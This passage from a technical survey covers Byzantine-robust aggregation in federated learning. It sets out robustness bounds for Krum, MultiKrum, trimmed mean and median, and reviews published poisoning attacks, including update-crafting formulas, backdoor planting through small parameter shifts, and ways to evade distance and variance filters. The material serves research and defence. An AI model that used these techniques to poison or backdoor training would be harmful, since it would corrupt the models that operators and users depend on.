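MultiKrum scores updates by their distance to their nearest neighbours, as Krum does, but averages the $m$ best instead of selecting one. Practitioners tend to prefer it, but according to Bareilles and colleagues nobody had proved that it was robust before their own paper. For $n=50$ and $f=10$, their bounds give the following values:

| Aggregator | $\kappa^*$ is at least | $\kappa^*$ is at most |
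|---|---|---|
| Krum, earlier analysis | 0.33 | 8.00 |
| Krum, 2026 analysis | 1.50 | 7.77 |
| MultiKrum with $m=n-f=40$ | 1.33 | 4.43 |

The general upper bound for Krum is $(\sqrt2+1)^2\,\frac{n-f}{n-2f}$, and the argument is short. Write $\Sigma$ for the honest spread, and let an update's score be the average squared distance to its $n-f$ nearest updates, counting itself. The average squared distance between two honest updates is $2\Sigma$, so some honest update has a score of at most $2\Sigma$, and so does the winner, whoever sent it. At least $n-2f$ of the winner's $n-f$ nearest updates are honest. The root-mean-square distance from the winner to these honest neighbours is at most $\sqrt{2\Sigma\,\frac{n-f}{n-2f}}$, and from the neighbours to the honest mean it is at most $\sqrt{\Sigma\,\frac{n-f}{n-2f}}$. Adding the two distances and squaring gives the bound. (The paper's main theorem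 prints the inequality the wrong way round, but the proof establishes an upper bound.)

The lower bounds come from explicit inputs, which also show how an attack can work. In the example for Krum, 24 honest clients send 1 and 16 send 0, so the honest mean is 0.6. Ten malicious clients join the honest minority by also sending 0. Since 26 clients now send 0 and 24 send 1, Krum outputs 0.

In a simple example of the optimised attack on MultiKrum, ten honest clients send −1 and thirty send 0, so the honest mean is −0.25. Ten malicious clients send a value just below +1. The rule must drop ten updates, and it drops the honest −1s because they are slightly further from the thirty zeros than the malicious values are. The output is about +0.25, the same size as the honest mean but with the opposite sign.

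The intervals for Krum and MultiKrum overlap, so the bounds do not prove that MultiKrum is more robust in this case. Krum does fall well short of the best conceivable aggregator, since its $\kappa^*$ is at least 1.5 and the universal limit is 0.33. Bareilles and colleagues leave open the exact coefficients of the trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median.

### What a wrong guess of $f$ costs

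Both rules require the server to choose a value for $f$, the number of malicious clients, which it rarely knows. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) studies a server that prepares for $\hat f$ malicious clients when there are really $f$.

If $\hat f$ is too low, there may be no guarantee at all. A trimmed mean that discards the three largest values in each coordinate keeps one of four enormous malicious values, and that one value can move the average any distance. If $\hat f$ is too high, the server remains safe but loses accuracy. The universal lower bound becomes

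$$\kappa \ge \frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f},$$

by the same argument as before, with $\hat f$ clients sending 1 and the rest sending 0. With 50 clients and 10 attackers, preparing for 15 raises the bound from 0.33 to 0.6, and preparing for 20 raises it to 1. Preparing for 10 when all the clients are honest still costs 0.25.

Chen and colleagues also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients and a trimmed mean. When four clients sent random noise and the server trimmed three values from each end, accuracy was between 11% and 26%, depending on how much the clients' data differed. Trimming four raised it to between 55% and 76%. With no attackers and very different data, accuracy fell from 66% with plain averaging to 43% when the server trimmed seven values from each end, leaving two per coordinate. With nearly uniform data, trimming seven lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

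The four attacking clients sent random noise that was not tuned to survive the trimming, so the accuracies with enough trimming would probably be lower under an optimised attack. Even with this crude attack, underestimating $f$ by one ruined accuracy, while overestimating it by three reduced accuracy substantially only when clients had very different data. A server that samples its clients also has to set $\hat f$ high enough for rounds that happen to include more attackers than usual.

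### When noise outweighs the gradient

An older criterion, $(\alpha,f)$-Byzantine resilience, concerns direction. It requires the aggregator's expected output to point roughly the same way as the true gradient $\nabla Q$:

$$\langle \mathbb{E}[A],\, \nabla Q\rangle \ge (1-\sin\alpha)\,\lVert\nabla Q\rVert^2 > 0, \qquad 0\le\alpha<90^\circ,$$

along with some limits on the size of the output. This is closer to what training needs, because a step that points roughly downhill reduces the loss if it is small enough. However, nobody can check the condition directly, since the output depends on what the attackers send.

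Researchers check a stronger condition in its place, which involves only the honest clients. It assumes that they all draw gradients independently from the same distribution, and requires

$$\nu^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert g_i-\nabla Q\rVert^2 < \lVert\nabla Q\rVert^2.$$

This variance-to-norm condition requires the noise in an honest gradient to be small compared with the gradient. The constant $\nu$ depends on the aggregator, and *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) lists the known values. For $n=50$ and $f=10$, minimum-diameter averaging has $\nu=\sqrt8 f/(n-f)=0.71$, so the standard deviation of the noise must stay below about 1.4 times the gradient's length. The coordinate-wise median has $\nu=\sqrt{n-f}$, which lowers the limit to 0.16 times the gradient's length. Krum's constant is about 19.6, which lowers it to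 0.05.

Noise variance is roughly inversely proportional to batch size, so meeting the condition for Krum would take batches about 770 times as large as for minimum-diameter averaging. Some of that difference may be due to looser proofs rather than worse aggregators.

The condition usually fails late in training. If the loss is smooth, the gradient's length near a minimum is at most a constant $L$ times the distance to it. If the noise also never falls below some level $\sigma_0$, the gradient is too short to satisfy the inequality once the model is within $\nu\sigma_0/L$ of the minimum. Guerraoui and colleagues apply this argument to clients who add noise to their gradients to protect their users' privacy, and conclude that no aggregator can satisfy the condition everywhere in that setting. The condition also fails under ordinary sampling noise whenever that noise persists near the minimum.

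Guerraoui and colleagues repair the theory by requiring the condition only where the gradient is longer than some $\eta$. Their theorem then guarantees that training reaches a model whose gradient has a length of about $\eta$. For minimum-diameter averaging without privacy noise, $\eta$ can be as small as $\nu$ times the noise level, which is 0.71 times the noise level in the example. The theorem gives no guarantee of progress once the gradient is shorter than $\eta$, which is when the attacks in the previous section stop the model from improving rather than just slowing it.

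The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so training can succeed without it. In over 2,000 runs with 15 clients on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the classifier often reached reasonable accuracy when the condition did not hold. Privacy noise still mattered a great deal. With six malicious clients and the strongest noise, accuracy stayed below 60% under the more damaging of two attacks, even with batches of 1,500. Without noise or attackers, it was about 84%.

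### Room from dimension

Three features of federated training enlarge the space in which an attacker can work. One is the number of parameters. Let each honest update have independent noise of standard deviation $s$ in each of $d$ coordinates. Two honest updates are then about $s\sqrt{2d}$ apart, and each is about $s\sqrt d$ from the mean. An attacker sends the honest mean with $\gamma$ added to a single coordinate. Its squared distance from a typical honest update is about

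$$s^2 d + \gamma^2,$$

which stays below the normal $2s^2d$ as long as $\gamma \le s\sqrt d$. With a million parameters, the attacker can shift one of them by a thousand standard deviations and remain as close to the honest updates as they are to one another. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault identified this weakness of distance-based rules in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018). They proposed Bulyan in response, which selects updates by distance and then also discards extreme values in each coordinate.

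A coordinate-wise check would catch a shift of a thousand standard deviations in one coordinate, but an attacker can evade it by moving every coordinate a little. If each of a million coordinates has standard deviation $s$, a shift of $0.5s$ in each is unremarkable in any one of them but moves the whole vector a Euclidean distance of $500s$.

The dimension $d$ affects the allowed error through the spread, even though it does not appear in $f/(n-2f)$ or in the bounds for Krum. In this example the spread is $s^2d$, so $\kappa=1/3$ allows an error of about $577s$. The plain average of 40 honest updates would have an error of only about $158s$ from sampling noise.

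Some estimators from robust statistics do better because they measure variance in every direction, not only along the coordinate axes. If a share $\delta=f/n$ of the updates is displaced by $D$ in a common direction, the variance in that direction rises by $\delta(1-\delta)D^2$. With $\delta=0.2$, a displacement of $2.5s$ doubles it. If there are enough clients to estimate these variances, the displacement an attacker can apply undetected no longer grows with $d$.

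These methods are hard to compute for large models. A table of the variances and covariances of a million parameters has a trillion entries, and Karimireddy and colleagues note that the computation in each round grows with the square of the dimension. A server can cut the vector into blocks and treat each one separately, but then the attacker can use the full allowance in every block. With a thousand blocks of a thousand parameters each, an allowance of $2.5s$ per block adds up to $\sqrt{1000}\times 2.5s$, or about $79s$. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) presents an attack that exploits this gap between the estimator in the proof and the one that servers can run in practice.

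### Room from time

An attacker who can do little in one round can repeat it in the next. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this defeats every algorithm that ignores which client sent which update, a class that includes Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean and the median when they see only the latest gradients. They assume unbiased honest gradients with noise variance at most $\sigma^2$, a fixed malicious share $\delta$, and a loss that curves upwards everywhere at a rate of at least $\mu$. For any such algorithm there is a training problem on which the expected excess loss after $t$ rounds is at least of the order of

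$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu},$$

and this floor does not fall as $t$ grows.

The proof compares two one-parameter problems. In the first, every client is honest, but in each round each client has probability $\delta/6$ of drawing a rare training example that produces a very large gradient. These examples are legitimate data and shift the best value of the parameter. In the second problem, there are no rare examples and the honest gradients have no noise, but malicious clients forge the same large gradients in the same numbers. With probability at least one half, the server receives the same collection of vectors in every round of both problems. An algorithm that ignores which client sent each vector must then produce the same model in both, and that model is wrong for at least one of them.

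With $\delta=0.2$, each client draws a rare example about once in thirty rounds, so among 50 clients the attackers need to forge fewer than two large gradients in a typical round. The theorem requires many clients, because the number of malicious ones, $\delta n$, must be at least $4(1+\ln t)$ for an attack lasting $t$ rounds. Ten malicious clients meet this condition for only four rounds, and a thousand rounds would require 32. The condition comes from a conservative estimate in the proof, so smaller systems may still be vulnerable.

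A server that remembers the senders can tell the two problems apart, because the large gradients come from different clients each time in the first problem and from the same few in the second. Worker momentum builds this memory into the updates. If all clients have the same data distribution and the malicious set stays fixed, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that momentum with a suitable robust aggregator reduces the average squared gradient over $T$ rounds at a rate of about

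$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac1n+\delta\right)}.$$

This goes to zero, so the permanent error disappears, but the attack still slows training. With 50 clients, $1/n+\delta$ is 0.02 without attackers and 0.22 with ten, so reaching the same accuracy takes roughly eleven times as many rounds, ignoring constants.

### Room from heterogeneity

Using past updates does not help against heterogeneity, because worker momentum does not remove the differences between workers' data. For example, a hospital with unusual patients looks much like a persistent attacker over time.

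Chen and colleagues (2025) turn this into a lower bound on the final model. They assume smooth losses, a constant step size and heterogeneity of at most $G^2$. For any aggregator robust to $\hat f$ malicious clients, there are losses for which the model either never moves from its starting point or has, in the long run, an average squared gradient of at least

$$\frac{\hat f\,G^2}{n-f-\hat f}.$$

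The construction turns the earlier example with 40 zeros and 10 ones into a training problem. Ten clients have a loss with its minimum at −1, and the other forty have the same loss with its minimum at 0. All clients follow the protocol, including those labelled malicious. A robust aggregator has to follow the forty, so if training converges, the model ends up at 0. But if the ten are honest and the malicious clients are among the forty, the best model for the honest clients is at −0.25. The squared gradient of their average loss at 0 is $G^2/3$, and further training does not reduce it.

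The upper bound after enough rounds has the same form, $90\kappa G^2$, but a much larger constant. For MultiKrum, with $\kappa = 4.43$, it is about $400G^2$, over a thousand times the lower bound. Nobody can tell from these theorems whether an attack on a given system will leave the model slightly worse, near the bottom of that range, or useless, near the top.

The choice of heterogeneity measure also matters, because an average can be the same whether many clients are slightly unusual or one is very unusual. Murata, Niwa and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Minimax Optimal Byzantine Robust Algorithm for Nonconvex Objectives*, compare two limits on the honest clients' distance from the common gradient. If the average squared distance is at most $\zeta_{\text{mean}}^2$, the best achievable error is of order $\delta\zeta_{\text{mean}}^2$. If the largest squared distance is at most $\zeta_{\text{max}}^2$,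 they prove that the best achievable error is of order $\delta^2\zeta_{\text{max}}^2$.

The algorithm keeps a client's momentum if at least half of all clients' momentums lie within a radius $\tau$ of it. Once the sampling noise has averaged out, any two honest momentums are at most $2\zeta_{\text{max}}$ apart, so setting $\tau = 2\zeta_{\text{max}}$ keeps all of them. A malicious momentum that passes the test must have at least one honest neighbour within $\tau$, which places it within $3\zeta_{\text{max}}$ of the honest mean. A share $\delta$ of malicious clients can therefore pull the average by at most about $3\delta\zeta_{\text{max}}$, and squaring this gives the stated order.

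Constants aside, the second limit is lower when $\zeta_{\text{max}}/\zeta_{\text{mean}}$ is less than $1/\sqrt\delta$. Murata and colleagues measured ratios of roughly 1 to 3 on several neural networks with heterogeneous data. With 20% malicious clients the cut-off is 2.2, which falls within that range, so it is uncertain whether the second limit is lower. It is clearly lower with 1% malicious clients, where the cut-off is 10. The server needs a good estimate of $\zeta_{\text{max}}$, which depends on data it cannot see, but it does not need to know $\delta$.

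### Do the attacks contradict the proofs?

Mathematically, successful attacks on Krum or the trimmed mean use up the error that the theorems allow, although they are sometimes taken as evidence that robust statistics does not work. In the two-dimensional example with four benign clients and two attackers, minimum-diameter averaging produced an update that pointed backwards, yet its squared error was only 0.625 times the honest spread. With $n=6$ and $f=2$, no aggregator can guarantee a squared error smaller than the spread. The attack reversed the direction of training while staying well below this limit because the honest signal was so small compared with the spread.

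The theorems are not necessarily reassuring. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that classical robust statistics mainly sought estimators that would stay finite despite a large share of bad data, and treated the quality of the estimate as secondary. That is enough to avoid an absurd answer, but training a model demands more, because an error in a consistent direction accumulates over thousands of rounds. Attacks and the lower bound for rules without memory both refute the stronger claim that a robust aggregator is enough to make training safe. An attack that did more harm than the theorems allow would mean that some assumption had failed, for example because there were too many attackers or the server had simplified the estimator to reduce computation.

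The guarantees also don't rule out backdoors. They limit the aggregate's distance from the honest mean but not the direction, so they allow any shift towards a backdoored model that stays within that distance. The convergence theorems bound the gradient of the average loss on the honest clients' data. If none of that data contains the attacker's trigger, two models can have the same loss and gradient on it and still give completely different answers when the trigger appears. A backdoor could therefore work every time even if the gradient were proved to go to zero. Chen and colleagues (2025) analyse only untargeted attacks, and Karimireddy and colleagues describe backdoors as a separate, open problem.

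## Experiments on distance-based selection: Krum, Bulyan and related rules

The theorems allow anything from slight to total damage, so experiments have to establish what an attacker can do to a particular model. Many of them test Krum and the aggregators built on it, which favour updates that lie close to others. Krum has three steps:

1. Compute the squared Euclidean distance between every pair of updates.
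2. Give each update a score, the sum of its squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours.
3. Output the update with the lowest score and ignore the rest.

With 51 clients, 12 of them malicious, Krum scores each update by its distances to its 37 nearest neighbours. It then keeps one update and discards the other 50, which lowers the model's accuracy even without an attack. In experiments by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 53.5% accuracy with Krum and 67.6% with Multi-Krum, which averages several updates.

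Multi-Krum has two versions. The simpler one computes the scores only once. The version that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested runs Krum, moves the chosen update to a selection set, and repeats this on the remaining updates until the set has $c$ members, where $n-c>2f+2$. It then averages the set. With 50 clients and 10 attackers, $c$ can be at most 27. If all ten malicious updates enter the set, they make up 37% of the average, compared with 20% under plain averaging.

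Bulyan adds a check on individual coordinates. It first runs Krum repeatedly to select $n-2f$ updates. Then, in each coordinate, it averages the $n-4f$ selected values nearest to their median. The rule needs at least $4f+3$ clients. With 51 clients and 12 attackers, it selects 27 updates but averages only three values per coordinate. If the 12 malicious updates are identical and all pass the first stage, the malicious value is the median in every coordinate where at least two of the 15 selected honest values lie on each side of it. All three averaged values in that coordinate are then malicious.

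The same studies usually test the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean as well.

### Small shifts in every coordinate

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that an attacker does not need to change any parameter by much. The malicious clients first compute honest updates on their own data and use them to estimate the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of each coordinate. They then all send

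$$u_j = \mu_j + z\,\sigma_j.$$

The attacker chooses $z$ so that the malicious value is likely to be the median. This requires $\lfloor n/2+1\rfloor$ clients at or beyond that value. The malicious clients provide $f$ of them, so

$$s = \left\lfloor \tfrac{n}{2}+1\right\rfloor - f$$

benign clients must happen to lie further out. Baruch and colleagues assume that the honest values follow a normal distribution and take the largest $z$ for which $\Phi(z) < (n-s)/n$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution below $z$ standard deviations. For $n=50$ and $f=24$, $s$ is 2, the limit is 0.96 and $z$ is 1.75.

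This formula gives a slightly too large $z$, because only the $n-f$ benign values follow the distribution. With 26 benign clients, on average only about one lies beyond 1.75 standard deviations, and the attacker needs two to do so. *Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2024) gives the condition as $\Phi(z) < (n-f-s)/(n-f)$, which lowers $z$ to 1.43. The limit falls quickly with fewer attackers: for $n=50$ and $f=10$, it is 0.47 with the original formula and 0.25 with the later one.

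Baruch and colleagues used larger shifts than their own formula gives. With 51 clients and 12 attackers, the formula gives about 0.6 standard deviations, but they shifted the parameters of an MNIST classifier by 1.5. On CIFAR-10, with 20% malicious clients, they used a shift of 1. Accuracy fell by 66% with Krum, 52% with Bulyan, 45% with trimmed mean and 28% with plain averaging. These must be relative falls, since the model reached only 59.6% without an attack, so the accuracies under attack were about 20%, 29%, 33% and 43%.

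Plain averaging did best on both datasets because it dilutes the malicious shift. On MNIST, 24% of the clients were malicious and each shifted its update by 1.5 standard deviations, so the average moved by only $0.24\times1.5=0.36$ standard deviations. Krum outputs a single client's update, so when it selects a malicious one, the model moves by the full 1.5. Plain averaging is still unsafe, because a single client can defeat it with a huge update. Baruch and colleagues suggest that an attacker who does not know the aggregator could have one client send such an update and use the others for the subtle attack.

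Krum accepts these malicious updates because noise in many coordinates keeps honest updates far apart. The squared distance between two honest updates is about $2\Sigma$, where $\Sigma$ is the mean squared distance of an honest update from the mean. If $f$ malicious clients all send the same vector, displaced from the mean by a distance $D$ in a direction unrelated to the noise, its squared distance from each honest update is about $\Sigma + D^2$. When $D^2$ is below $\Sigma$, this is less than $2\Sigma$, so Krum can select the malicious vector even if only one client sends it.

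With several attackers, $D$ can be larger, because only $n-2f-1$ of a malicious update's nearest neighbours are honest and the rest are copies of it. An honest update has $n-f-2$ honest neighbours at a squared distance of $2\Sigma$. The malicious score is therefore lower when

$$(n-2f-1)(\Sigma+D^2) < 2(n-f-2)\Sigma, \qquad \text{or} \qquad D^2 < \frac{n-3}{n-2f-1}\,\Sigma.$$

Shifting every coordinate by $z$ standard deviations gives $D^2=z^2\Sigma$. With 25 clients and 5 attackers, the condition becomes $z<1.25$.

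Özfatura and colleagues tested several values of $z$ with those numbers of clients, on CIFAR-10 with identically distributed data. Multi-Krum accepted all the malicious updates at $z=1$ and none at $z=1.5$, as the estimate predicts. Accuracy was 45% at $z=1$ and 87% at $z=1.5$, close to the 88.5% without attackers. But the estimate is rough. For Baruch and colleagues' 51 clients and 12 attackers, it gives a limit of $z=1.36$, yet they report that Krum still selected malicious updates at $z=1.5$.

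Bulyan's first stage had the same cut-off. At $z=1$ all the malicious updates passed it, and although only 29% of their coordinates survived the second stage, accuracy fell to 33%. Trimmed mean had no sharp cut-off:

| Shift $z$ | Malicious values that trimmed mean kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.9% | 72.7% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 36.4% |
| 1 | 63% | 47.9% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 45.1% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 42.9% |

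At $z=0.25$ nearly every malicious value got through but did limited harm. At $z=2$ the server discarded most of them, yet the attack still cut accuracy by more than half. Discarded malicious values still do harm because the server also drops honest values from the opposite end. In contrast, an update that Krum or Multi-Krum rejects has no effect.

The same kind of shift can carry a backdoor. Baruch and colleagues trained a model on triggered images with a penalty on each parameter's distance from $\mu_j$, measured in units of $z\sigma_j$, and then forced every parameter into the range $\mu_j\pm z\sigma_j$. A $z$ of only 0.2 was enough to plant the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, with 12 attackers among 51 clients and a white square in the corner of the image as the trigger, backdoor accuracy was 95% with Krum, 84% with Bulyan and 81% with trimmed mean. Main-task accuracy fell by 4 to 8 points. With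 plain averaging, backdoor accuracy was 7%, though in a separate test on MNIST the attackers raised it to 100% with a larger $z$ and more weight on the backdoor in training.

The proofs for Krum assume that honest gradients vary little compared with their length, an assumption that usually fails late in training. The abstract of the conference version of *A Little Is Enough* gives high variance between clients as the condition for its attack. The paper therefore describes a common weakness, although a reviewer for NeurIPS (2019) wondered whether its main message was a tautology, since it amounts to saying that defences fail when their assumptions do.

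### Reversing the honest mean

Moving every parameter in the same direction regardless of the gradient is a strange way to sabotage training. *Fall of Empires* takes the more obvious approach of pushing the model backwards. If $\bar g$ is the mean of the benign gradients, all malicious clients send

$$u = -\epsilon\,\bar g, \qquad \epsilon>0.$$

*Fall of Empires* reports that Krum fails against a short reversed gradient. Earlier tests had scaled the reversed gradient to a large length, and Krum easily rejected it. The attack succeeds when the aggregator's output has a negative inner product with the true gradient, because a small step then increases the loss.

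The experiment used 25 clients on CIFAR-10, 11 of them malicious, and started the attack only after the model had made some progress. Krum failed when $\epsilon$ was small, and still failed at $\epsilon=1$, but it withstood the attack at $\epsilon=10$. The estimate above explains the pattern. The malicious vector is $(1+\epsilon)\lVert\bar g\rVert$ away from the honest mean, and with 11 attackers the limit is

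$$(1+\epsilon)\lVert\bar g\rVert < \sqrt{11\,\Sigma} \approx 3.3\sqrt{\Sigma}.$$

If the mean gradient is half as long as $\sqrt\Sigma$, for example, Krum accepts any $\epsilon$ up to about 5.6. This limit rises as $\lVert\bar g\rVert$ shrinks during training, so Krum may later accept an update that it would reject early on.

The coordinate-wise median has the opposite weakness. If 12 of 25 clients are attackers and they all send values below the honest ones, the median is the smallest honest value. For example, if the honest values are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two attackers send −4 and −2, the median is −0.1 although the honest mean is 0.1. More extreme malicious values do not weaken the attack, since the median depends only on their rank. *Fall of Empires* found that the median failed for positive $\epsilon$, and that training stalled even when the attackers sent zeros.

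In these experiments, the attacker controlled 44% or 48% of the clients, close to the theoretical maximum. With 5 attackers among 25 clients and $\epsilon=0.4$, Özfatura and colleagues measured 84% accuracy with Multi-Krum, compared with 89% without an attack. Even if Multi-Krum accepts all five malicious updates among the 18 it averages, the result keeps 61% of the honest mean, so the model learns more slowly but in the right direction. Bulyan reached 70% in the same test.

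### Searching for the largest accepted update

Fang and colleagues searched for a shift size that Krum accepts, whereas the attacks above fix the size in advance. Their attack raised the error rate of a neural network on MNIST from 11% to 75%. When Shejwalkar and Houmansadr repeated it on MNIST with identically distributed data and 20% malicious clients, accuracy fell by only 20.5 percentage points. They point out that the attack works better on the artificially heterogeneous data that Fang and colleagues generated.

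Their tailored attacks use the largest $\gamma$ for which Krum selects a malicious update, or for which Multi-Krum selects all the malicious updates. They also tested their two agnostic attacks, Min-Max and Min-Sum. Min-Max caps the crafted update's largest distance from any benign update, and Min-Sum in effect caps its distance from the benign mean.

The table shows how many percentage points each attack took off the model's accuracy when 20% of the clients were malicious and knew the benign gradients. The Purchase dataset contains shopping records in 100 classes. FEMNIST contains characters handwritten by 3,400 people, each of whom is a client, so the data naturally differ between clients.

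| Data and aggregator | Accuracy without attack | Fang and colleagues | *A Little Is Enough* | Tailored | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Krum | 53.5 | 21.8 | 9.9 | 43.6 | 17.4 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum | 67.6 | 12.6 | 20.5 | 36.8 | 27.8 | 30.8 |
| CIFAR-10, Bulyan | 66.9 | 12.3 | 33.8 | 45.6 | 35.5 | 44.5 |
| Purchase, Krum | 62.1 | 6.0 | −15.8 | 61.3 | 60.6 | 59.1 |
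| Purchase, Multi-Krum | 91.9 | 13.7 | 1.5 | 21.4 | 20.4 | 18.4 |
| FEMNIST, Krum | 69.3 | 18.3 | 0.9 | 30.0 | 0.1 | 9.8 |
| FEMNIST, Multi-Krum | 86.6 | 34.5 | 15.7 | 78.8 | 79.5 | 61.7 |

Optimising the size clearly helps, as the tailored attack beat that of Fang and colleagues in every row. An attacker who did not know the aggregator usually did almost as well with the better of Min-Max and Min-Sum. The measure slightly favours the server because it takes the most accurate model from any round, so a model that learned something before the attack ruined it is scored at its earlier peak.

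The negative number for Purchase means that *A Little Is Enough* improved the model by 15.8 points. This is probably because Krum normally outputs one client's noisy gradient, whereas the crafted update is the average of many gradients plus a small shift. On this dataset, the reduction in noise apparently helped the model more than the shift hurt it.

Knowing the benign gradients helps an attacker most against Krum. On FEMNIST, the tailored attack on Krum removed 30.0 points with that knowledge and 2.9 when the attacker had to estimate the gradients from its own data. On CIFAR-10 with Multi-Krum, the corresponding figures were 36.8 and 35.3. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr suggest that an attacker who knows the gradients can tune its update exactly to Krum's selection of a single update, while averaging keeps honest updates in the result whatever the attacker knows.

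The direction of the displacement can matter as much as its size. Against Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10, moving against the standard deviations lowered accuracy by 36.8 points. Moving opposite to the mean gradient lowered it by 14.2 points, and using the mean gradient's reversed signs lowered it by 16.3. The reversed signs worked best on MNIST, and the opposite gradient worked best on Purchase. An attacker can find the most damaging direction in advance by simulating a small federation on its own clean data, for example with 20 benign clients and 4 malicious ones. The direction that did the most damage in these simulations also did the most in the full system.

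Fang and colleagues also proposed a defence in which the server computes the aggregate with and without each update, then rejects the updates that most increase the loss or error on a validation set. It stopped some of their attacks on trimmed mean but was less effective for Krum. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr defeated it with enormous malicious updates. The underlying aggregator removes all of these updates, so leaving one out barely changes the result, and they score about the same as the honest ones. The server then accepts some of them, and they are large enough to ruin the model. On the Purchase dataset, the attack reduced accuracy by 89 percentage points.

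### Where the ranking changes

Özfatura and colleagues ran the earlier attacks in a common set-up before comparing them with their own. They trained a ResNet-20, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, 5 of which were malicious and knew the benign updates. Each table cell gives the accuracy with identically distributed data first and heterogeneous data second.

| Attack | Multi-Krum | Bulyan | Trimmed mean |
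|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2 / 88.1 | 87.6 / 86.0 | 87.8 / 86.7 |
| *A Little Is Enough* | 55.8 / 49.7 | 47.1 / 34.7 | 72.8 / 42.1 |
| Reversed mean | 83.8 / 73.2 | 70.0 / 46.3 | 84.9 / 77.9 |
| Min-Max | 61.6 / 86.9 | 67.2 / 82.2 | 42.9 / 18.0 |
| Min-Sum | 55.1 / 27.2 | 41.1 / 21.6 | 47.5 / 32.5 |

Most of the attacks worked better on heterogeneous data, as the theory predicts. The exception was Min-Max, which had almost no effect on Multi-Krum with heterogeneous data but was the strongest of the four attacks on trimmed mean. This is probably because Min-Max's constraint depends on the two benign clients that are furthest apart. In heterogeneous data these clients can be very unusual, so the attack chooses a displacement that Multi-Krum rejects but trimmed mean, which has no such cut-off, does not.

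Shejwalkar and Houmansadr say that Min-Max generally allows larger displacements than Min-Sum, but this depends on how the benign updates are arranged. Suppose that most of them are at distance $r$ from the mean, in unrelated directions, and two others are at distance $3r$ on opposite sides, so that they are $6r$ apart. An attacker who moves the malicious update at right angles to these two can take it $\sqrt{36-9}\,r$, or about $5.2r$, from the mean with Min-Max and $3r$ with Min-Sum. If there is only one such outlier, the largest distance between benign updates falls to about $3.2r$. Min-Max then allows a displacement of only $r$, while Min-Sum still allows about $3r$.

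The two studies disagree about how well Min-Max works against Multi-Krum. The attack removed 79.5 points on FEMNIST and about one point on heterogeneous CIFAR-10. The studies used different models, numbers of clients, types of heterogeneity and possibly versions of Multi-Krum, and any of these could explain the disagreement. Results also vary between runs. The standard deviation was 16 points over Özfatura and colleagues' three runs of *A Little Is Enough* against Bulyan with identically distributed data.

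Their clients sent momentums with $\beta=0.9$, so this much momentum does not stop the attacks. Farhadkhani and colleagues had better results in 2022 with $\beta=0.99$. The higher $\beta$ may explain the difference, but the models and some of the attacks also differed.

The attacker needs little computation. With 25 clients and a network of about 700,000 parameters, Min-Max took 32 milliseconds per round on a data-centre GPU, and *A Little Is Enough* took less than one millisecond.

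### Filtering by the direction of greatest variance

Distance-based rules miss these attacks because distance adds up the noise from every coordinate. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr therefore proposed a filter that looks for the direction in which updates vary most. They call it Divide-and-Conquer, or DnC:

1. Choose $b$ coordinates at random and ignore the others.
2. Subtract the mean from each shortened update.
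3. Find the direction $v$ along which the results vary most (the top right singular vector of the matrix of centred updates).
4. Score each update by its squared projection on $v$ and discard those with the highest scores, typically as many as there are attackers.
5. Optionally repeat with other random coordinates. Average the full updates that survive every repetition.

If the malicious updates share a displacement, that displacement adds variance in one direction and $v$ should point along it. Discarding updates with large projections then removes the malicious ones. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr give a condition under which this works. If honest and malicious updates have a standard deviation of at most $\sigma$ in every direction, and the malicious share is $\varepsilon$, the projections separate the two groups when the distance between their means is at least

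$$\sqrt{\frac{6}{\varepsilon}}\;\sigma.$$

With 20% malicious clients, this is about $5.5\sigma$ and does not depend on the number of parameters. Sampling weakens the result. If the server examines 10,000 of a million coordinates, an evenly spread displacement keeps only a tenth of its length among them, so the whole displacement must be about $55\sigma$. By the earlier estimate, Krum's limit with 25 clients and 5 attackers is $1.25\sqrt\Sigma$, or about $1250\sigma$. The condition explains why the filter can work but does not guarantee that it will, because it describes whole probability distributions, and 50 clients are far too few to estimate the variance in every direction of a 10,000-dimensional space.

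DnC worked well in the experiments with identically distributed data. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed an adaptive attack that assumes the attacker knows DnC and all the benign gradients, but not the random coordinates. The attack searches for the largest displacement at which all the malicious updates survive. On CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy by 6.1 points, from 67.6% to 61.5%, and no other attack they tried on DnC did more damage. The strongest attack on Multi-Krum reduced accuracy by 36.8 points. When many malicious updates survived DnC, they were close to the honest mean and did little harm.

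The defence failed on heterogeneous data when attackers knew the benign gradients. On FEMNIST, Min-Sum then reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 7.3%. Honest updates in that dataset point in many directions, so the direction of greatest variance may not be the malicious one. When attackers had to estimate the benign gradients from their own data, no attack reduced accuracy by more than 12.7 percentage points. The losses were much larger when updates were grouped and resampled to make them more alike, a proposed remedy for heterogeneity. Even attackers who did not know the benign gradients could then reduce accuracy by up to 79.1 points.

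### Concentrating the change in a few parameters

Bulyan's second stage was meant to stop attackers from hiding a large change in a few parameters. Newer attacks get around it by choosing parameters that affect the model so strongly that a plausible change to each is enough.

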